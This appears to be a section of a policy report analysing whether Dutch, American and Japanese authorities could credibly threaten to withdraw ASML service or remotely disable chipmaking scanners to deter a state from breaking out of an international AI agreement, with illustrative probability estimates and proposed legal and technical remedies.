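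The companies obeyed quickly. By 30 May Synopsys had told its staff in China to stop sales and services and take no new orders, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Synopsys halts China sales due to US export restrictions* (2025), which drew on Reuters. It stopped before it fully understood the rules, and planned to wait for clarification. By mid-June it was again selling some hardware and ready-made chip designs, but not its main software, according to TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly Resumes Limited Sales in China* (2025). ASML would probably react similarly to a clear order to withdraw service, stopping everything first and then asking its lawyers what it could resume.

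Commerce soon withdrew the restrictions. Synopsys (2025) said in a second statement that it had received a letter on 2 July cancelling them with immediate effect. The cut-off had lasted 34 days for Synopsys and about 40 for Siemens.

Washington had answered China's April export controls on rare earths with restrictions on EDA software, ethane, jet engines and nuclear equipment. In late June the two governments confirmed a deal under which China would review applications to export controlled goods and the United States would cancel its measures. Oman Observer's *US lifts curbs for chip design software due to trade war truce* (2025), a Reuters report, quotes a person familiar with the American discussions as saying that Washington had "escalated to de-escalate". On this account, Washington imposed the restrictions partly to trade them away.

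The planners would conclude that Washington can cut off a critical technology within days, and that Beijing can regain access by making concessions. They would also see that the cut-off had little time to do harm. Customers usually run EDA software on licence keys that last for months or years, so most Chinese designers could presumably keep using the copies they had. The keys would have expired during a long cut-off, but this one ended too soon. Similarly, if ASML withdrew service from Chinese fabs for five weeks, most of the scanners would still be running when its engineers came back.

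#### Other controls that governments traded away

In April 2018 the US imposed a ban that nearly destroyed ZTE. Trump intervened after speaking to Xi, and in July the Commerce Department lifted the ban in return for a $1bn fine, $400m in escrow and a new board. In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 AI chip to China, and in July it said it would allow the sales again. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked that decision to the rare-earth deal with China.

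The same thing happened that autumn to the "affiliates rule", the extension of the American blacklist that had threatened Nexperia. Commerce published the rule on 30 September 2025 and suspended it on 10 November. Kharon, a sanctions-risk research company, quotes treasury secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Washington was suspending it "in return for" China's suspension of its new rare-earth rules.

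The two countries are still trading these measures. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027, the date to which China extended its own suspension. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that Chinese experts urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage. Even if they dislike the practice, it shows them that some American controls can be negotiated away.

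The EDA restrictions, the affiliates rule and the Dutch order to Nexperia were quite different measures, but the government behind each relented within about seven weeks. A planning office that expected the same after a breakout would prepare its fabs to go two months without foreign help, which is not very difficult.

The allies also quarrel in public, as they did in June 2026 over an EUV tool that American officials suspected was in China. *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* (Shilov, 2026) quotes ASML's reply that such rumours were "inaccurate and damaging to our reputation". The dispute would suggest to the planners that Washington distrusted the company it would most need in a breakout. But they should be careful with this evidence, because the allies were arguing about a suspected machine and peacetime sales, and an open breakout might unite them.

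### The controls that have lasted

A planning office that looked only at the reversals would be overconfident. The Netherlands has kept EUV tools out of China through several Dutch cabinets, three US administrations, the trade deal of January 2020 and the truce of November 2025. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan have also widened their controls on other chipmaking equipment since 2022. The US Commerce Department has kept Huawei on its blacklist since May 2019, through the truces that followed.

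Even the EDA deal supports this. The person who spoke to Reuters expected many of the restrictions to go away and the two countries to return to where they had been in February or March 2025. By then Washington had already banned American toolmakers from servicing advanced Chinese fabs, and it kept such older restrictions when it gave up the new ones.

The difference probably lies in what each control was for. Washington imposed the EDA restrictions during a trade dispute, as something to bargain with. It imposed the scanner controls to keep advanced chipmaking out of Chinese hands, so lifting them would defeat their purpose. Nvidia's chips don't fit this explanation well. The controls on them had a similar security purpose, but Trump allowed H20 sales to China in 2025 and said that December that Nvidia could also sell its more powerful H200 there.

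A shutdown after a breakout would have the same purpose as the scanner controls, which suggests that the governments might go through with it. But it would be harder for them than the controls have been. The controls blocked EUV sales to China, but ASML had never made any there, and no Chinese fab has stopped as a result. The planners have no example of the Dutch government ordering a company to disable machines that a Chinese fab already owned and was using.

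### The "Broken Nest" proposal

In *Broken Nest*, two American academics, McKinney and Harris (2021), proposed something similar for Taiwan. They thought China could probably conquer the island even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with naval connections had told them that Beijing hoped to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 to respond. If so, the United States could no longer rely on deterrence by denial (convincing an attacker that it will fail) and would need deterrence by punishment (convincing an attacker that even success will leave it worse off).

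"Broken Nest," by McKinney and Harris, suggests that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invaded. China would then lose its most important chip supplier in the middle of a war, and the economic damage would last for years. As a precedent, McKinney and Harris cite Sweden's threat during the Second World War to wreck its own iron-ore mines if Germany invaded.

McKinney and Harris knew that Beijing might doubt the threat, and offered several ways to make it credible. Taiwan's leaders could announce in advance that they would never let the fabs fall into enemy hands. The United States could plan to evacuate the engineers. An "automatic mechanism" could destroy the fabs once someone had confirmed the invasion, though they didn't explain how it would work or who would confirm the invasion. They also wanted Washington to reassure Beijing that it would not support Taiwanese independence,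 so that China would lose less by waiting.

#### The critics

Most critics attacked the assumption that China would care enough about the fabs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that China wanted Taiwan long before the island had a chip industry and would want it just as much if it were poor and agrarian. It also argues that talk of blowing up TSMC helps Chinese propaganda, and that the threat is unnecessary because the fabs would stop working without American machinery and support.

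Eric Chan of the US Air Force writes in the Global Taiwan Institute's *TSMC* that a war would do many kinds of harm, some of them greater than the loss of the chips. Chinese leaders want a strong technology industry but do not need one to stay in power. Chan would rather Taiwan used TSMC for deniable pressure in smaller disputes, for example by quietly delaying the expansion of its plant in Nanjing.

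In *Broken Nest*, a US Army War College podcast, Cliff (2022) partly agrees with Chan. China exports more than $600bn of goods a year to the United States and Japan and would probably lose that trade in a war, so losing the fabs would add relatively little to the damage. Cliff's more fundamental objection is that outsiders can't calculate how much Beijing would sacrifice for Taiwan, because the island's value is almost entirely symbolic. He still thinks the proposal has some merit, since anything that makes an invasion more damaging to China helps to deter it.

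The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* opposes destroying TSMC because Taiwan needs advanced chips to make missiles, and losing them would weaken its defence. It recommends a chip embargo on China instead.

*Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (McKinney, 2024) argues in reply that a threat doesn't have to outweigh everything else. China has wanted Taiwan for 75 years and has not invaded, because the costs have always exceeded the benefits. Losing the chips would raise the costs of an invasion, while gaining them would raise its benefits. McKinney cites a well-known Chinese economist who called in 2022 for seizing TSMC to protect China's industrial security.

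He also argued that withholding service would not be enough, because Chinese engineers, given time, would probably find a good enough solution, as they had with DUV tools. He therefore welcomed Bloomberg's report that ASML could stop its EUV tools remotely, because a remote stop could disable them almost at once and would be less likely to happen by accident. He thought the involvement of ASML and the Dutch government made the threat more credible. But China could block the command by cutting the 15 fibre-optic cables that connect Taiwan to the internet.

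#### How the debate applies to a breakout

Chan's argument about relative costs is weaker in peacetime. If China left an AI agreement and nobody attacked China, a shutdown could be one of the largest costs it faced, alongside trade sanctions. Cliff's point about symbolic value still applies, because a government that thinks advanced AI will decide its place in the world might accept almost any economic loss to get it.

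McKinney's worry about the cables applies even more strongly to a breakout, where the owner of the tools would resist the shutdown. A fab can disconnect its own scanners much more easily than China can isolate an island.

McKinney also warns that peacetime export controls use up the threat, as a MATCH Act ban on service would, because each one gives China a reason to replace what it can no longer buy.

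### An illustrative estimate

The planners could use all this to roughly estimate the chance that a remote stop would succeed. Five things would have to happen, and the chances below are illustrative guesses because nobody has data to measure them.

| Step | Chance | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Governments agree that there has been a breach | 0.8 | Allies have disputed the facts before |
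| Washington assents | 0.9 | It has traded controls for rare earths |
| The Hague gives the order | 0.6 | Unclear legal power; fear of retaliation |
| The vendor complies | 0.9 | Legal risk; danger to staff in China |
| The command arrives before the fabs isolate their tools | 0.5 | The state chooses the date and controls the network |

If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one says nothing about the others, the chance of a shutdown is the product of the five:

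0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.19

The planners must weigh the chance of a shutdown, *p*, against what they stand to gain. If a successful breakout is worth 1, a breakout that ends with disabled scanners is worth −3, and staying in the agreement is worth 0, the expected value of a breakout is (1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 3, or 1 − 4*p*. This is negative when *p* is above 0.25. If *p* is 0.19, the expected value is about 0.2, so the state would go ahead, though not by a wide margin.

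The threat can deter the state even if a shutdown would probably fail, because the state would lose three times as much from a shutdown as it would gain from a successful breakout. A one-in-four chance that the shutdown would work is therefore enough. A modest change in any of the guesses could reverse this conclusion.

#### If the steps move together

The steps are probably not independent. A crisis grave enough to overcome Dutch doubts would also make Washington firmer and ASML's managers more willing to take legal risks. If the steps were as closely linked as possible, every step would succeed whenever the least likely one did. The chance of a shutdown would then be 0.5, the figure for the last step, and the breakout's expected value would be −1. Depending on how closely the steps are linked, the same five guesses can therefore imply anything from a breakout worth trying to a plainly foolish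 one.

The planners can partly choose where they fall in this range, because they decide what kind of crisis to cause. Suppose the guesses in the table are averages over two equally likely kinds of breakout. In an open breakout, the state announces its withdrawal and converts its fabs openly. In a quiet one, it stays in the agreement, denies everything and converts a few production lines at a time.

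| Step | Open breakout | Quiet breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Breach agreed | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Washington assents | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| The Hague gives the order | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| The vendor complies | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| The command arrives in time | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All five | 0.38 | 0.08 |

Averaged over open and quiet breakouts, the chance of a shutdown is 0.23, slightly above 0.19 but still below the threshold. The threat would nevertheless deter an open breakout, though a quiet one would still be worth trying. A quiet breakout would presumably produce fewer chips, but even if it were worth only half as much, the threshold would be 0.5/3.5, or about 0.14, well above the 0.08 chance that it would lead to a shutdown. A negotiator who relied on this threat would therefore also need inspections good enough to turn quiet breakouts into open ones.

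#### If the state prepares

The state has the most influence over the last step, the arrival of the command. If its fabs disconnected their scanners before the withdrawal, the chance that the command arrived might fall from 0.5 to 0.1. The chance of a shutdown would then be about 0.04 if the steps were independent. Even if all the governments acted together perfectly, it could not exceed 0.1, compared with 0.25 before the fabs disconnected.

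Fabs that disconnected their tools in preparation would lose remote support, and disconnecting hundreds of tools at once would alert ASML. However, the fabs could do it gradually and say that they were protecting trade secrets. Since Bloomberg's 2024 article, any careful Chinese fab has had a good reason to disconnect its tools, whether or not it plans to make forbidden chips.

The starting figure of 0.5 is probably too high for China, because Bloomberg's sources described a remote stop for EUV tools and China has only DUV tools. If the other four guesses are independent and stay the same, the last step would need a probability of about 0.64 to reach the threshold.

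Withdrawing service avoids this problem, because an unplugged scanner still needs spare parts. Without the last step, the chance of success rises to about 0.39. It would be about 0.52 if The Hague's figure were 0.8, which is reasonable because the minister has clear power to refuse licences. Both figures are above 0.25, but that threshold assumes the state loses 3 from a shutdown. It would lose much less from a slow decline. If the loss were 1, the threshold would be 0.5, and service withdrawal would barely deter the state. If the state could make enough chips before its scanners failed to gain overall, it would not be deterred even if withdrawal were certain.

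#### If the stakes look different from Beijing

The planners' estimates of the gain and loss from withdrawing can matter more than their estimates of any of the probabilities. Withdrawal is worthwhile only if the chance of the loss is below the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

| Gain from a successful breakout | Loss if the scanners stop | Chance needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.14 |
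| 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.77 |

A government that expected AI to give it a decisive military advantage might put the gain at 10. The chance needed to deter it would then be 0.77, which is higher than these guesses allow even for an open breakout. A government that thought powerful AI could escape everyone's control would put the gain much lower, and a weak threat might be enough to deter it.

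The reversals of 2025 affect the size of the loss as well as its probability. The loss of 3 is based on the scanners staying disabled for a long time. If the planners expected Washington to lift the shutdown within two months in exchange for concessions, they might put the loss at 1, and the threat would have to be twice as likely to work.

Staying in the agreement may also leave a state worse off. If its planners suspect that the United States is about to break out, they might value staying in at −1. They would then accept a breakout with an expected value as low as −1, which raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.5. McKinney and Harris make a similar point when they pair their threat with reassurances. Good verification of American compliance could do as much to deter Beijing as a more reliable way to stop its scanners.

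The calculation differs for other states. South Korea's fabs depend on EUV tools, the kind that ASML can reportedly stop. If South Korea withdrew, and the last step had a probability of 0.8 with the rest unchanged, the overall probability would be about 0.31, enough to deter at the original stakes. If the United States withdrew, other governments would have to act against its wishes, and American planners would probably put the chance of that close to zero.

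## How authority could be settled before a crisis

The threat has two main weaknesses. The Dutch government has no clear power to order a remote stop, and a fab that expects the command can unplug its scanners first. Governments could fix much of this in peacetime, while fabs still want new tools and nobody is retaliating. A trade ministry could start some of this work alone, but the rest would need several governments and, in one case, changes to the machines.

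### Conditions that outlast the agreement

The easiest remedy is a clause in export licences and contracts. When the Dutch minister licenses a scanner, an upgrade or a batch of parts for export, the licence could require the buyer to accept that ASML will end service, and may disable the tool, if the buyer makes forbidden chips or shuts out inspectors. ASML would put the same terms in its sales and service contracts. They would be written as a survival clause, which stays in force after the rest of a contract has ended. The clause would also have to stay in force if the buyer's state withdrew from the treaty, and it could, because the fab signs the contract and the state does not. If China left an AI agreement, its departure would not in itself release SMIC from its promises to ASML.

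The clause would mainly remove ASML's legal doubts, because a fab that had agreed in writing to a shutdown could hardly persuade a Dutch court that the shutdown was unlawful. Scher and Thiergart also think that shared export controls, under which exporters would in effect need a licence from an international authority, would be hard to make robust to a country that later decides to break the arrangement. The clause would help with that problem too.

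The clause would cost the government almost nothing, but ASML would have to bargain hard for it. It would cover only tools ASML has yet to deliver, and most of China's immersion tools are already there. ASML could add the clause for those tools when a fab renews its service contract. The contract could also cap the spare parts a fab keeps, much as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets its council cap chip production so that no state can break out quickly.

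A licence condition does not cover goods that need no licence. ASML sold one such component to a Chinese military research institute in 2024, according to Techzine's *ASML supplied essential component to military institute in China*. A contract condition would cover such a sale, but Beijing could forbid its companies to sign, or Chinese courts could ignore the clause. The ministry would notice a refusal if it asked ASML each year what share of the tools in each country the clause covered. If that share stopped rising while fabs bought more from dealers in used machines, the remedy would be failing.

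#### The Dutch debate on conditional sales

In 2026 Dutch writers argued over a related idea, restricting who may buy the most advanced scanners. Campaigners had already asked for something similar in December 2025, when about 25 people protested in Amsterdam to urge the government and ASML to stop supplying companies that develop superintelligence, according to PauseAI (2025), which organised the protest. The following June, ASML invited Elon Musk, who is planning an enormous chip factory in Texas called Terafab, to speak by video at a closed technology conference. Some employees objected, according to NL Times' *ASML invites Elon Musk to internal tech event, prompting employee backlash* (2026). *Elon Musk cancelen is van de zotte*, published on the Dutch opinion site Wynia's Week, accused the objectors of lacking curiosity and argued that Musk could do more for ASML than the Dutch government.

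Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten then proposed in the daily de Volkskrant that ASML should sell its most advanced scanners only to organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI peacefully, safely, sustainably and under democratic control. Their main target was Terafab. Van Gerven (2026), an editor at the trade magazine Bits&Chips, replied there on 9 July in *You can’t address AI’s risks by banning ASML’s exports*. He thought their concerns were justified, since AI is advancing faster than governments can establish democratic oversight, if they try at all. But he argued that only international agreements can set meaningful limits.

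Van Gerven has the stronger argument on enforcement. A treaty can define a forbidden chip, but "safe" and "democratically controlled" are too vague for a customs officer to apply. Most scanner buyers also don't develop AI. TSMC makes chips for other companies, and Terafab is unusual because its owner would use the chips itself. Finally, a test at the point of sale wouldn't stop a buyer who passes it and changes course years later.

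The Netherlands would also be acting against Washington if it imposed a condition aimed at Musk. Every Dutch restriction on ASML so far has come under American pressure, as Casteels (2026) points out in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*.

The two positions can be combined. ASML could now start putting a survival clause in its contracts that would take effect only if the buyer's country joins an agreement. Many of the tools would then already be covered when negotiators defined the forbidden chips.

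### A standing order

Ministers could sign an order in advance that takes effect when a stated event occurs. Once an agreement existed, the Dutch government could use the Sanctions Act to write such an order for withdrawing service. Parliament would have to pass a statute before the government could write one for a remote stop.

The most important part of the text is the trigger, which should be an event anyone can observe, such as a notice of withdrawal or a state's refusal to admit inspectors for 48 hours. If the trigger had been "credible evidence" of a breach, the disputed American claim of June 2026 that an EUV tool had reached China might have met it. Tying the order to refused inspections would also expose some states that cheat quietly, because they would have to admit the inspectors or lose the service.

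The order should name the minister for foreign trade and a deputy, so that a cabinet crisis or an absence would not delay it. It should also specify what happens if the cabinet can't agree. If the order stood unless the full cabinet voted within a week to suspend it, a divided cabinet would leave it in force.

This would remove most of the doubt about The Hague. In the earlier example of a state that gives notice on 1 March 2027, the ban on service would begin that day instead of on 4 April. Starting the ban at notice would also cover a state that declares its withdrawal effective at once. The order would fit Dutch policy better than a ban on China would, because it is country-neutral and applies to any state that leaves. A minister carrying out a treaty would also not appear to be taking instructions from Washington, which matters in The Hague. After talks in Washington about the MATCH Act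 in June, Sjoerdsma seemed mainly irritated, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026).

However, publishing the order would anger China years before any breakout. Keeping it secret would avoid that but deter nobody. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower secretly gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in an emergency. This may have made retaliation more certain, but it could not deter Moscow, which had not heard of it.

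An observable trigger can still be set off by accident. A flood at a fab or a visa mix-up might keep inspectors out for two days. Scher and colleagues recommend hotlines between the American and Chinese governments for AI matters, and a call could resolve most such cases within the week. Abuse is a harder problem. During a trade dispute, a government might stage a quarrel over inspections to cut off a rival's fabs. The draft treaty's review of protective actions would help little, since an accused council member could block the finding.

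Signs that the order was weakening would appear before a crisis. If ministers began to call it one option among several, or officials kept adding exceptions to its trigger, a foreign planner would be right to return to a lower estimate of the chance that the Dutch would authorize disabling the tools.

### Permissions that expire

A standing order to disable a scanner must still be carried out, and a remote stop signal must still reach the machine. If the scanner instead needed a permission that expires, it would stop without receiving a signal. Hardware-level proposals for AI chips already take this approach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes operating licences that expire on a set date and act as a remote off-switch if nobody renews them. Scher and colleagues suggest chips with locks that need approval from several parties to keep running. They also mention "mutual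 killswitches", with which the United States and China could each permanently shut off the other's data centres.

A scanner's control software could check a signed key every 90 days. An engineer could bring the key on a memory stick, so the scanner would need no network connection. Nobody appears to have proposed such a design for scanners in detail.

The Dutch government has already let an export permission expire without having to announce a ban. According to van der Lugt, it approved a licence to export EUV technology to China in 2018 and did not renew it when it ran out in 2019, before ASML had shipped a machine. A cabinet afraid of retaliation would find it much easier to do nothing than to sign an order, and if a tool needed a key that expired, doing nothing would stop it.

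#### Who should be able to refuse

If several governments shared control of the keys, the voting rule would matter a great deal. Suppose the Netherlands, the United States and Japan each hold a vote, and they decide independently on four renewals a year. After a breakout, each has a 0.6 probability of refusing renewal. In ordinary times, each wrongly refuses one renewal in a hundred because of an error or a trade dispute.

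| Rule for stopping a tool | Chance it stops after a breakout | Chance of a wrongful stop in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any one government can refuse | 0.94 | About 11% |
| Two must refuse | 0.65 | About 0.1% |
| All three must refuse | 0.22 | Below 0.001% |

No fab would accept an 11% yearly risk of wrongful shutdown. Thirty-day keys would reduce the forbidden output after a breakout, but they would raise that risk to about 30%. The rule of two is the obvious compromise, but its estimated risk of wrongful shutdown is probably too low. The estimate is based on the two refusals being independent, and Washington might press an ally to join it in a trade dispute.

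Ministers should not vote on each renewal. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, warns that when an agreement has a fixed end date, interested parties can time their lobbying to it. A cabinet that renewed keys every quarter would face that pressure each time. Technical staff could issue the keys instead, but would have authority to do so only if inspectors had certified the fab.

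#### How a lock could fail

Buyers might refuse the locks, and Beijing would probably consent only if the machines that print American AI chips had them too. ASML would not welcome them either. Its *Our business strategy* lists deeper customer trust first among six priorities and describes keeping customers' systems running around the clock, which would be hard to reconcile with building in a lock. Chinese fabs could buy domestic scanners instead. In *ASML and the West's technology dilemma*, the economics writer Weldon reports research finding that earlier American export restrictions worked well in the short run but then pushed Chinese firms to spend more on research and file more patents. The first sign of a switch to domestic scanners would be their rising share in new fabs.

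The lock would also be a target for hackers. Someone who stole the signing key could keep a withdrawing state's tools running, or could withhold genuine renewals and hold the world's chipmakers to ransom. *From foresight to execution*, a paper from the Dutch international relations institute Clingendael, considers how attackers could compromise robots and self-driving vehicles through a malicious vendor update, and calls for independent audits of vendor updates. Updates to lithography scanners would need the same audits. If the signing key were split among several governments, a thief would have to steal from more than one of them.

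A broken lock would be easy to miss from outside because the fab would look like any other working fab. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellite images and electricity use to confirm that a fab has shut down. If a fab still drew full power after its keys expired, somebody would probably have broken the lock. Inspectors could also let one tool's key expire each year, with the owner's consent, and check that the tool stopped.

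### Protecting the vendor

ASML leaves judgements about national security to governments, so it would probably obey a lawful order to disable its tools. It worries that Chinese fabs would then sue, the Chinese government would seize ASML's property and ASML's engineers would face arrest.

Under a state indemnity, the government would promise to pay any damages that a court awarded against ASML for obeying the order, so taxpayers would bear the financial risk. The American Defense Production Act is a partial model, since it protects companies from damages for complying with its orders, though only in American courts. Another is the common pool through which Dutch insurers, reinsurers and the state have shared terrorism claims since 2003. The Netherlands should share the cost with other countries. If claims came to €5bn and countries with half the world's output shared them in proportion to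 their economies, the Dutch part would be about €100m.

Suppliers would also want indemnity. Engineers Online's *Amerikaanse chipwet kan doorwerken in ASML-toeleverketen* (2026) reports that the MATCH Act would affect them mainly through parts and service, though its effect on their orders is not yet known. The indemnity would have to specify how far down the supply chain it applied. It would also have to cover only what the order required. Otherwise, ASML might stop more machines than it had to, knowing that the state would pay.

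Money can't protect an engineer from prosecution in China. A government could at most pay for relocation and keep local staff out of any work on locks or commands, so that they could truthfully deny involvement.

ASML's annual report would be a good test of the indemnity, because the company has to warn investors about serious risks. If ASML still described its exposure to a shutdown in the same terms after the government signed, that would suggest its lawyers did not believe the promise, and Beijing should not believe it either.

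### Japan's matching commitment

Japan's participation changes how much a shutdown hurts, but none of the five steps in the earlier estimate. If Nikon could send engineers and new immersion tools, and Gigaphoton could replace the lasers, the withdrawing state might put its loss at 1 instead of 3, and the threat would have to be twice as likely to work to deter it. Japan's signature may therefore matter as much as a better Dutch statute.

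The natural form is a pair of identical orders, published on the same day. It would be better for each order to depend on the treaty's trigger, with a promise to consult, than on the other order. Making the orders depend on each other would ensure that neither country acted alone, but hesitation by either government would cancel both. Japanese law already allows orders of the first kind.

Tokyo would invite the retaliation that Chinese officials have reportedly threatened, so it would want guaranteed mineral supplies first. The commitment could also fail unnoticed if Japanese companies' Chinese subsidiaries took over ASML's repairs using parts already in China. A rush of lithography parts to those subsidiaries beforehand would show up in Japan's monthly trade statistics.

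### Exercises and public declarations

The Netherlands has simulated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan (Taipei Times, 2024) and could also rehearse a breakout. The exercise would include the ministers who would sign the order, the customs service, ASML, and officials from Tokyo and Washington. Its most useful result would be the number of hours between the trigger and the last refused shipment. ASML could also test a lock or a stop command on a retired machine.

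Exercises cost little, but they can embarrass a government by showing that a minister hesitates or that the order has a legal flaw. The government would benefit from finding such problems but would have to keep them secret. Demonstrating a remote stop would also teach every fab to disconnect its tools. Governments should therefore publicise only exercises in withdrawing service, which a fab can't evade by disconnecting, and rehearse everything else in private.

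A public declaration would give the Dutch government something to lose by backing down. It would work best if it stated plainly what happens on the first day after a state leaves, and if each new cabinet repeated it. If a new prime minister declined to repeat it, other governments would rightly doubt the commitment.

### What the remedies do to the estimate

The planners roughly estimated a 0.19 chance that a remote shutdown would succeed, below the 0.25 needed to deter at the original stakes. Each remedy replaces one or two of the five guesses with new guesses.

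| Remedy | Step it changes | Chance of a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.19 |
| Indemnity | Vendor complies: 0.9 to 0.98 | 0.21 |
| Standing order | The Hague gives the order: 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.29 |
| Expiring permission | Tools stop despite the fab: 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Standing order and expiring permission | Both of the above | 0.52 |
| All three | All of the above | 0.57 |

A standing order alone just clears the threshold, and only if the fabs have not prepared. If they had isolated their scanners and the last step had fallen to 0.1, the total would be 0.06. A key keeps most of its value against a fab that has prepared. It would also stop the scanners in some cases where the Dutch hesitated, so its total of 0.35 is probably too low. If that raised the Dutch step to 0.8, the total would be 0.47.

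The more valuable remedies would thus generally take governments longer to adopt. A contract clause is available now but changes little. The key changes the most, but it needs the consent of the states it would be used against.

### Service first, remote stop last

Governments could escalate in stages. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists penalties for breaking its proposed rules on chipmaking equipment, ranging from denying future access to the equipment, to export controls on the offending firms, to coordinated sanctions. The draft by Scher and colleagues treats sabotage and force as a last resort, after trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. A similar sequence for scanners might run as follows.

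| When | Act | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| On notice of withdrawal, or when inspectors are refused | Stop exports of new tools, upgrades and spare parts | Nobody; the standing order applies |
| One week later | End all repairs and support at fabs that make AI chips | Standing order, unless the cabinet suspends it |
| Within 90 days | Let those fabs' keys expire | Technical staff, who lack a certificate |
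| After a formal finding of breach | End service at other advanced fabs; Japan stops selling photoresist | Cabinets in The Hague and Tokyo |
| Last | Remote stop | Full Dutch cabinet, under a new statute |

The early acts have the strongest legal basis and do the least harm if the alarm is false, since a fab can wait two weeks for a part. Threats to take them are also more credible, because a government that would never risk a car-chip shortage on the first day might well hold back a shipment. At each stage, the governments should publish the conditions for ending the measure. The draft treaty requires this for its protective actions, along with a statement of their purpose and targets.

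The serious drawback of this sequence is that any competent fab would have disconnected its scanners by the time the cabinet considered a remote stop, so putting the stop last comes close to giving it up. That loses little against China, because nobody has shown that ASML can stop DUV tools remotely, but it loses more against South Korea, whose fabs rely on EUV. To keep the advantage of surprise, a government would have to use its most aggressive measure first, on the thinnest evidence and without calling on the other state to comply. Most governments would refuse to do that, so a threat that depended on it would not be very credible.

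### The case against fixing authority in advance

A standing order would also bind later parliaments. The Dutch parliament would have approved the treaty and perhaps a statute, but a parliament elected six years later might not want to risk the country's car industry to uphold them. Members also care about ASML, and are unlikely to let officials decide what happens to the company without a vote. In a committee debate in September 2025, the GroenLinks-PvdA member Thijssen said that with ASML the Dutch had gold in their hands, according to a transcript on the Eerste Kamer's website. A yearly vote to renew the order would meet this objection, but it would also give lobbyists a fixed date to work towards.

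Automatic measures also leave less to bargain with. Because Washington could trade away its software restrictions in 2025, it got rare earths moving again, though its next threat became harder to believe. If a state left the agreement over a grievance that the others could settle in a month, a cut-off that no minister could hold back might harden its position. Finke, who assumes that states do not hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, argues that an agreement which leaves its members too little sovereignty makes violations more likely, and that states will prefer one with a plausible way out. He proposes four months' notice of withdrawal, which is shorter than in about 70% of 86 international agreements that other researchers had analysed. The states whose signatures matter most might never sign a treaty that promised to stop a member's fabs.

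States that keep the agreement would also have reason to worry, because locks on every advanced scanner would give other governments partial control over Taiwanese, Korean and European fabs. Europeans experienced something similar in June 2026, when Washington ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its most advanced models. As Casteels recounts, they went without the models for nearly three weeks. Governments that remember this will be slow to give Washington a vote on whether their factories run.

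These objections are strongest against the lock and the remote stop and much weaker against withholding service. A minister can resume shipments the day a state readmits the inspectors, parliament can repeal the order, and an ally's mistake would not stop a fab overnight. Governments could therefore settle the authority to withhold service in advance with little risk of regretting it. The lock would strengthen the threat far more, but governments would have to negotiate it with the states that have the most reason to refuse.
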